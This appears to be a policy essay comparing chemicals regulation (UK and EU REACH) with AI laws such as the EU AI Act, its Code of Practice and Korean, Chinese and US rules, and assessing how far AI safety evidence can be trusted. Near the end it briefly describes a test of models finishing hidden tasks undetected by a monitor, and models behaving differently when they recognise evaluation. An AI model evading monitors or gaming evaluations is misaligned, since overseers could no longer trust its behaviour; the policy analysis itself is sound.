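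Spending the £2.17 billion would have added little new knowledge about hazards. Defra expected British registrations to reach the same conclusions as the EU ones, since most would use the same studies. Companies warned that they might not register at all, which could have left British manufacturers without some chemicals.

The total is uncertain. The ministry later gave a range of £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion, depending on how companies met the requirements. In RPC (2026), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's cost estimates, called the evidence for the £2 billion figure limited and asked why Britain needed its own system if HSE could use information from the EU's.

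The government has postponed the deadlines repeatedly, according to Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) and *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026):

| Year of decision | Deadlines for full registration |
|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2023, 2025 and 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| 2026 | October 2029, 2030 and 2031 |

Companies must register the most hazardous substances and those with the highest tonnages first. Even these registrations may now not reach HSE until almost nine years after Britain left the EU system. HSE's deadlines for checking 20 per cent of dossiers have also moved, to between 2030 and 2036. The ministry's consultation on the latest postponement drew 210 respondents, mostly businesses, and 205 of them ranked keeping the old deadlines last. Environmental groups also wanted new dates, but preferred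 an option with an earlier first deadline.

The government has cut what companies must file. Under the alternative model, they will submit their conclusions about a substance's hazards instead of the full data behind them. HSE can demand the data later through a "transitional evaluation". The impact assessment assumed it would do so for about 21 substances a year, or 0.1 per cent of the total.

In 2024 the ministry proposed to make up for the missing hazard data by asking for more detail on how people in Britain use each chemical and come into contact with it. It had found that companies often left this information incomplete in their EU dossiers. In the consultation, 42 per cent of respondents disagreed that the extra detail would help and 20 per cent agreed. Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) reports that the government dropped the requirement but kept the cut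 in hazard data. The government intends to start from EU decisions on dangerous chemicals and depart from them only for compelling reasons.

A minister told the House of Lords in July 2026 that the new model would cut one-off costs by around 70 per cent, according to Westminster Brief's reproduction of the debate. Companies would still pay about £630 million, based on the impact assessment's figures. The Chemical Business Association, a trade body, similarly warns in Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm* that the cost will probably run into hundreds of millions of pounds.

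Ownership of the studies could still be an obstacle. Some companies fear legal action if they copy safe exposure levels from ECHA's website without paying the study's owner, so even a short list of conclusions may not be free to reuse. A consultation on the legal text closed on 10 November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*). Most dossiers in Britain's system currently contain little data, as HSE acknowledged in its report on 2025.

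Britain's experience is better evidence about how governments behave than about how suppliers do. No deadline for full registration has arrived, so nobody knows how many companies would have given up their British sales. But ministers gave way several times to a threat they could not easily test, over data from which they would have learned little.

Britain has done better with new substances, for which companies must still supply full hazard data. HSE received 116 such registrations between 2021 and 2025, or about 23 a year, while the EU received about 106 a year between 2022 and 2025. Britain's rate is about a fifth of the EU's, roughly in line with the relative size of its economy. The two counts use different definitions, but they give no sign that suppliers of new chemicals are avoiding Britain. HSE's small caseload also let it check 51 of the dossiers (44 per cent), and it asked for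 more data on 11 of those 51.

An AI developer usually owns its test results, so it would not have to buy them from a group of competitors. It could send a second government the report it wrote for the first at very little cost, but getting the developer to agree to this is harder.

### AI products that reached Europe late

Europe is a large market for AI, but not the largest part of the leading developers' business. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025. That October, it said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide. The EU figure is 15 per cent of the worldwide one, but this is only a rough guide to Europe's share of users. Leaving out people who never used search lowers the percentage, while comparing monthly with weekly users raises it. Europe's share of revenue may be higher, since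 Europeans are richer than the average user and more likely to pay.

Companies have delayed products even in a market of that size. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, from the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, saying that having to make its products work with those of other companies could compromise users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones at the end of March 2025, about five months after their American launch.

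Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, the same month. Ireland's data protection regulator had asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said it could offer only a second-rate product without that data. Meta launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025, at first with only text chat.

Meta has been more stubborn about some of its downloadable models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licences for Llama 3.2, released that September, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the multimodal models. Meta gave these models away, so it lost no direct sales by excluding Europe. In the model's terms, P was small, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh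 it.

Apple and Meta had an interest in blaming regulation, since both were in dispute with the EU at the time and a delayed product puts pressure on officials. Still, their complaints were specific enough to show which rules they found burdensome. Apple objected to a rule about how its products must work, and Meta mainly disputed what data it could use for training. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research consistent with these complaints.

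None of these companies blamed a duty to submit safety tests, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. A developer can file a report without redesigning its product, so a duty to provide evidence should cause fewer delays than the rules Apple and Meta objected to. That may not hold if regulators use the evidence to demand changes to the model, because developers would then count those changes as part of the harm from disclosure.

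### Smaller buyers acting together

Suppose five countries are each worth €60 million a year to the developer in the earlier example. Any one of them would lose the model if it demanded its own evidence. If all five accepted the same file and a single body reviewed it, the profit at stake would be €300 million, and the developer would pay for the tests only once. Complying would then be worth €200 million, compared with €125 million for leaving all five.

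The arrangement depends on the countries refusing the model together. If the developer held out, businesses in each country would press their government to admit the model without the file, and the group would lose leverage as members gave in. More people could also see a shared file, which would raise the risk of a leak. A joint reviewer with a few staff and strict secrecy rules would reduce that risk.

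Governments already cooperate on test methods. Christoph (2026) notes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that an international network of AI safety institutes includes Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Canada alongside the EU and the United States. But agreeing on how to test a model is much easier than agreeing to keep it out of their markets, and the network's technical work does not commit any member to exclude a model.

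Smaller buyers could avoid the problem by reusing evidence that developers prepare for Europe. Christoph proposes that every report to the EU include a standard summary of the version tested, the evaluators' access, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. An Australian regulator could then decide whether the work met Australian standards without ordering a duplicate. Without a common format, each government will probably design its own template, and developers will have to prepare several sets of documents.

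This proposal is sensible because governments need to agree only on what a report should contain, and each can decide how much risk to accept. But evaluation methods are changing faster than the standards that would make results comparable, and there are few qualified evaluators. Countries that hope to build their own AI industries may prefer their own systems, even at a higher cost. Other countries can reuse a report only if the developer hands it over or the EU has permission to share it.

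Some evidence will be of little use abroad. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is about as informative in Nairobi as in Brussels, but a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests in German is much less useful for predicting how it responds in Swahili. Chemicals have the same difficulty, since a solvent is equally toxic everywhere but people use it differently. A small country could take the general results from the EU's file and ask the developer only for the local tests, which would keep C low.

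### A penalty milder than exclusion

A threat to exclude a product is most convincing when the country can do without it. If a country's hospitals and businesses depend on a foreign AI model, blocking the model would hurt them, and the developer knows this. A smaller penalty may be more effective because the government would be willing to impose it.

The EU's carbon border levy charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium for the greenhouse gases emitted in making them. An importer that cannot get emissions data from its supplier may still bring in the goods, but has to pay according to a default value. The European Commission normally bases this value on average emissions in the country of origin and adds a mark-up. In December 2025, it set the mark-up for most goods at 10 per cent for 2026, rising to 30 per cent from 2028.

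A steel mill might emit 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, in a country where the average is 2. The default value, which is that average plus a 30 per cent mark-up, would be 2.6 tonnes. Once the levy is fully phased in, at a carbon price of €80 a tonne, an importer without the mill's data would pay an extra €88 per tonne of steel. The importer therefore has a good reason to ask for the data, and the mill to provide it. But a mill that emits 3 tonnes is better off withholding its data, because the default is lower than its actual emissions.

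An AI regulator could treat a model without test results as if it had failed the tests. It might bar the model from government contracts, or require companies offering it to add the safeguards they would need for a model known to be dangerous. The regulator would have to assume something close to the worst plausible result. If it assumed only average risk, the developers with the most worrying results would have the most to gain by withholding them.

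## How AI laws bind developers outside the importing country

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on AI developers in other countries, whereas REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, regulates a foreign manufacturer's customers but not the manufacturer. A company in Singapore that supplies a general-purpose AI model to Europeans must document the model and, if the model is powerful enough, notify the European Commission and test it for serious risks. Under Article 2, these duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

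The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, delaying the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the new wording. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

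### Importers and the EU market

The EU AI Act gives importers duties only for high-risk systems. Under Article 23, a firm that imports American hiring software must check that the maker has assessed the product, written the technical documentation, attached the EU's CE safety mark and appointed a representative in the EU. An importer with sufficient reason to think the software breaks the rules must not sell it. A firm in Rotterdam that pays for access to a Singaporean AI model has no comparable duty to check the model's paperwork.

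Making the AI developer liable avoids the problem in the S.P.C.M. case, where importers were liable for information that only their suppliers had, because the developer already has the test results. Article 53 also requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. If it refuses, they can complain to the Commission through the channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026). But the developer may have nothing in the EU that a regulator can act against, whereas REACH always makes someone in the EU liable.

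Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer places a model on the EU market when it first offers the model there through a programming interface, a cloud service, a chatbot website, a phone app or a download, even for free. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that reads the law differently should expect a dispute.

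### From training to launch

Suppose the Singaporean company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, for a total of 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is among the most capable, and therefore classifies it as a "model with systemic risk".

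The company can do this calculation before training begins. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which may be months before launch. The company may have no test results to send at that stage, and its notification only has to show that the model meets the condition.

The company can argue that its model is an exception, for instance by submitting benchmark forecasts that show unremarkable abilities. The European Commission will not accept good safeguards as a reason, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument, which is sensible because otherwise every developer would have a reason to object.

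The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. REACH registration, which depends on tonnage, has no such safeguard for highly toxic substances imported in small amounts.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation for every general-purpose model, including how they trained and tested it and what the evaluations found. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. But they have to show the technical documentation only if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, requests it.

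REACH requires a dossier before the first shipment, whereas the AI Act has no registration number for models and no completeness check before launch. This is the largest difference between the two laws. It spares developers a delay and spares the AI Office files it has no time to read. However, an official can find a missing chemical registration by searching ECHA's database, but must ask an AI developer for its documentation to learn whether it has been written. A developer that expects no request may put off writing it.

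The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies around the world received one.

Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. Like the annexes of REACH, Article 55 requires a company to produce evidence it might not otherwise have. The annexes name particular tests, but Article 55 largely lets the developer choose which tests to run, at least until the EU adopts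 technical standards.

### What the authorised representative does

Before launch, Article 54 requires the Singaporean company to appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative must:

- verify that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its duties under Articles 53 and 55
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market
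- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, when it makes a reasoned request
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model

The AI Office can deal with the representative in addition to the developer or instead of it, so it doesn't have to pursue an overseas company for a document if the representative actually has it.

An authorised representative acts for the developer but does not take over its liability, as an only representative does under REACH. If the Singaporean company skips its safety tests, that company is fined, and the amount depends on its own turnover. This is an improvement on the chemicals rules, under which the liable party can be a tiny firm.

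The representative's duty to verify compliance looks harder to carry out. REACH requires an only representative to have practical experience with chemicals, but Article 54 sets no equivalent condition for AI. A compliance firm can easily confirm that a report on biological weapons tests exists, but it would need specialists to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Many representatives may not employ such specialists.

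If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaching the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. In theory, this lets the Commission learn of suspected breaches at every foreign developer that has to appoint a representative. But the developer chooses and pays the representative, which would lose a client by resigning, and a representative that asks few questions will seldom find a reason to resign. A resignation could also leave the AI Office without its contact in the EU just as it learns of a problem. Article 54 has no rule on who keeps the ten-year file afterwards.

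### Developers with no office or assets in the EU

"A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the press, as Stan reports. She is right about who has to obey the Act, but fines can be hard to collect. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can enforce a fine against a bank account or subsidiary in a member state. If the developer has neither, the Commission would need help from a foreign court, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties.

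The Commission would then have to rely on the developer's wish to keep selling in Europe. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and a developer with paying European customers would probably comply, because the EU has jurisdiction over those customers and the cloud firms that serve them. Large American developers also have European offices and revenue, so this weakness hardly matters for them.

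The EU AI Act is harder to enforce against a developer that earns nothing in Europe. Suppose a small laboratory in Shenzhen uploads a powerful model that anyone can download, then breaks the Act by appointing no representative and ignoring the AI Office's letters. The laboratory has no European sales to lose, and withdrawing the download would not delete the copies people already have. The Commission could warn companies against using the model, but it might never get the test results.

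### Open models and downloaded weights

A developer can publish its model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can run the model on their own computers. The Act partly exempts developers who do this under a free and open-source licence. They do not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office, provide information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an authorised representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

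The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do. The developer may not charge for the model or offer it only on its own website with advertising, but it may sell optional support.

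The exemption ends if a model has systemic risk. It exists because an open release already provides transparency, but published weights are a poor substitute for safety evidence. Anyone can test whether an open model helps with a cyberattack, but only after its release, and no one is required to. Openness also makes some risks worse, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

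Efficient training can keep a capable model below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, this comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold. Unless the Commission designates such a model as posing systemic risk, its developer could supply it throughout the EU under a suitable licence without testing it for systemic risks or appointing a representative there.

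The Act does not set a 70-billion-parameter threshold for the full systemic-risk duties, although *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), says these duties apply to frontier models of at least that size. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the Act's compute threshold.

A developer abroad places its model on the EU market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository for people in the EU to download. The developer, not the website hosting the file, is then responsible for the model. A company in Munich that downloads the model and runs it unchanged does not take over the developer's duties, whereas a company that imports an unregistered solvent does take on the duties for that solvent.

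The Munich company would take on some of those duties if it changed the model substantially. The European Commission's rough test is whether the new training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For most models, the company would then have to document only its changes. For a model with systemic risk, it would also have to meet the Article 55 duties for the modified version, because the original developer could not have foreseen the new risks. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

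Responsibility can also pass to another company when a developer excludes use of its model in the EU. Suppose the Singaporean company supplies its model only to a firm in Seoul, which builds it into a tutoring app sold in Spain. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market, and the Singaporean company is responsible for it. But if the Singaporean company had clearly and unequivocally excluded any use in the EU, including in other firms' products, the duties would fall on the Seoul firm.

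Of the rules for models, this one is closest to REACH's treatment of importers, and it creates the same difficulty. The Seoul firm would have to provide evidence about a model it did not train, and the model's developer wants to avoid Europe. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models might not count as a full exclusion, because they still let Europeans use products that contain the models.

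### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to models with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe.

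xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also missing from the list of signatories.

Chinese developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, although around 190 organisations signed it, including Meta. Lenovo, which mainly makes computers, is the only Chinese-owned signatory that 虎嗅网 names. Chinese models are still entering European products. The same commentary notes that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building the Qwen models into its product-design software.

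Signatories to the Code's safety chapter must send the AI Office safety evidence without waiting for a request. By the time they place a model on the market, they must submit a Model Report covering its risks, evaluations and safeguards. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report resembles a REACH dossier, except that the developer can launch the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond.

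The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas the Act requires only that developers report them "without undue delay". As Kodama and Chen set out, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The European Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, and it may reduce fines for signatories that have kept their commitments. These modest incentives have been enough for most of the relevant developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’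 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the companies behind the most advanced models have signed.

However, signing is easier for developers than sharing evidence. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, in March 2026, an EU official said larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even the training-data summary that the Act requires, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so this is better evidence of how developers cooperate voluntarily than of how the Act now operates.

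### South Korea, China, California and New York

Other governments have also passed laws that can apply to foreign AI developers. The table compares their main requirements with the EU's.

| Law | What triggers it | Evidence required | Who receives it | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Technical documentation; for systemic risk, evaluations and incident reports | AI Office, often only on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
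| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Representative: large revenue or a million daily users in Korea. Safety duties: 10<sup>26</sup> operations and further criteria | Results of risk assessment and risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Fine of 30 million won |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering the Chinese public a service able to influence opinion | Security assessment, including tests of training data and answers | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension; blocking of services from abroad |
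| California's SB 53 | Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar, with a more detailed framework and faster incident reports | The public and the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

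South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, is the closest to the EU's in how it binds foreign companies. A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, or it had an average of a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the results of the company's safety work to the ministry. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, Korea treats the foreign company as the offender.

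The Korean penalty is very small, though. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, a fine of 30 million won is 0.003 per cent, a thousandth of the 3 per cent the EU can impose. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. The fine gives a large developer little reason to comply, although it might well do so anyway to stay on good terms with a government whose market it wants to enter.

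China comes closest to a "no data, no market" rule. Since 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to assess the chatbot's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration, which in practice it does before launch. The national technical standard is more specific than Article 55. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked using internet controls that China already operates.

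Much of that evidence is about whether the government finds a chatbot's answers politically and socially acceptable, so it would be of limited use to a regulator worried about biological weapons or loss of control. The system also shows little about how frontier developers abroad respond to such a condition, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

Neither of the two American laws requires developers to file evidence before selling in the state, so they are not strictly importer-side rules. Many of the companies that SB 53 covers are headquartered in California. The law does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative, and it has no procedure for taking a model off the market. Its wording might cover a developer in Hangzhou, but California would find it hard to collect a penalty there.

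Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 lets California fine a large developer it can reach for failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours under its own law.

California also protects employees who report dangers or breaches of the law, which may reveal evidence that a company would rather withhold. But this protection covers only staff based in the state, so it would not protect an engineer in Hangzhou who reported a failed safety test.

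## What AI safety evidence can be demanded and how far it can be trusted

Signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must submit a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. This is the fullest safety document that AI developers send to the EU without waiting for a request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter in 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The AI Office still has to judge how reliable each report is, and AI evaluations are much less settled than the chemical tests in REACH's annexes.

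### What a Model Report contains

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. California's list is similar, but Kodama and Chen note that it includes serious crimes an AI system commits by itself and leaves out manipulation.

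A Model Report must include:

- a description of the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, and of how the developer intends it to behave
- an analysis of each risk, with an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be
- all evaluation results that help explain those risks, and how the testers ran and scored each evaluation
- the safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, and their limitations
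- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- the security measures that protect the model from theft
- the reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

The developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. The AI Office can therefore check fairly easily whether the developer kept to its limit, but showing that the limit allowed too much risk will be harder.

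For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of what the testers gave the model and how it responded, and the AI Office can ask for more. This goes further than REACH, under which ECHA normally sees only a summary of a toxicity study. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model cannot hack, that it refused to try, or that the test software crashed. An official who has the samples may be able to tell which.

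Signatories may not redact the report unless national security law requires it. They must update it before releasing any deliberate change that undermines their reasons for accepting the risk and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for their most capable models. They only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### How much of this one developer publishes

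Model Reports are confidential, but a system card gives some idea of what one might contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

| Required in a Model Report | Public system card | Assessment |
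|---|---|---|
| Model description | General account of training data and methods; link to the principles the model should follow | Summarised |
| Risk analysis | Separate assessments of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment; no separate section on nuclear or radiological weapons | Mostly included |
| Evaluation methods and results | Scores, grading rules and comparisons with people and earlier models | Included in detail |
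| Samples of inputs and outputs | No quoted examples of the model's shortcomings in AI research | Omitted for that risk |
| Safeguards | Types of protection and results of attempts to get past them | Included, partly in summary |
| Outside evaluation | Long statement from METR on AI research | Included for that risk |
| Security | Brief mention of controls against theft | Summarised |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | A conclusion and reasons for each main risk, some based on unpublished data | Partly included |
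| Plans for the next six months | No section on this | Omitted |

These omissions show what a legal duty could add to voluntary publication, though they do not breach the Code, because the card is not the Model Report. For example, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, based partly on internal measures it considers too sensitive to publish. If it relies on those measures in its Model Report, it cannot redact them from that report. Anthropic also names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, so the AI Office can direct its requests to a company within the EU.

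METR's statement shows how much an outside evaluation can depend on the developer. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, but under the Code, at least 20 are appropriate for most evaluations. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

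Outside reviewers can also help readers who are not allowed to see the confidential parts of a safety report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published METR's review alongside their own assessment of misalignment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. A government with no right to the full document could at least learn whether an outside organisation thought the company was hiding too much.

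### Five differences from a chemical test

Laboratories in India and Germany can run a prenatal toxicity study by following the same OECD guideline. AI evaluators have few agreed methods, and even a shared test can give different results when it is run differently. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221. But a regulator with a cut-off of 0.57 would have flagged only Opus 5 on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one.

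The object being tested is also less stable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks after the card for Fable and Mythos 5.1. The company replaced Fable and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), making three new models in ten weeks. Even for a single release, testers often examine several versions. Anthropic ran some of its weapons tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, because the finished model would have refused the tasks. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it provides little evidence of how well the finished model resists misuse.

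The Code has an equivalent of read-across, the REACH method of using data from a similar chemical. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from differences that do not matter for risk, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. This is reasonable for a smaller version of an existing model, but, like poor read-across, it could fail if two models with similar scores differ in something the benchmarks do not measure.

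Repeating an evaluation is difficult partly because a model can respond differently to the same question. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who ran ten attempts would see no successes about 90 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>), compared with about 5 per cent of the time for 300 attempts. A score is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't give the number of attempts. Human judges can also disagree. When chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 could help with a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

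An outside team also needs the model and the test materials to repeat the work. The Code suggests that developers can show their results are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office their test data, code and methods. Publishing these would make checking easier, but developers could then train their models on the test questions.

On paper, the Code also has a stricter independence rule than REACH. It requires outside evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the developer, and free from its control when they reach conclusions. Under REACH, a toxicology laboratory can depend financially on the manufacturer that hires it, and regulators trust its work largely because government inspectors monitor the laboratory. However, AI testing has no equivalent of Good Laboratory Practice, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself.

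The weakest point in AI safety evidence is probably the link from a test result to actual harm. In toxicology, if rats show no ill effects at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a regulator might divide by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people, and treat 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day as safe. The factor of 100 is crude, but it turns a test result into an exposure limit. AI evaluators have no comparable method. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for a notable result, but nobody can convert those scores into the chance that a person with basic training would succeed in making a weapon.

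Experiments with people come closer. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The result suggests that AI can replace much specialist knowledge in planning. But the exercise had only five teams, none of them had to carry out their plan in a laboratory, and designing a defence may require different skills from building a weapon.

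### Prompts, tools and computing power

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. They can raise it by improving the instructions, providing software tools, letting the model reason for longer or training it further for the task. The Code requires developers to try at least as hard as a relevant attacker could. Without that rule, a developer could make a capable model look harmless by testing it badly.

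A model can score lower on a safety test when it reasons more. LinuxArena measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9 per cent with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, reached 15 per cent in both settings after Anthropic optimised its instructions in the same way. Mythos Preview faced an older and weaker monitor, so differences between the two models' scores may partly reflect the change in monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining the company's current oversight, partly because that oversight had improved. Another company using the same model with a weaker monitor could not rely on that conclusion.

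An evaluation with a small time or computing budget could easily underestimate a model that people will use with a larger one. CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, gives a model the company's old code, logs and messages and asks it to find the causes of problems that engineers have since solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 carried out shorter investigations with the same budget, but Anthropic did not think this affected the score much.

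Tests of safeguards have a different problem, since they are informative only if the safeguards are in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a filtering gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Mythos Preview was available through the affected route for roughly two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of the problem, and nobody stole the model. A pre-release test of those filters could have been accurate and still misled a regulator about the protection in place.

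### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, whereas a solvent is equally toxic whether or not anyone is testing it. Good evaluation results therefore do not necessarily show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

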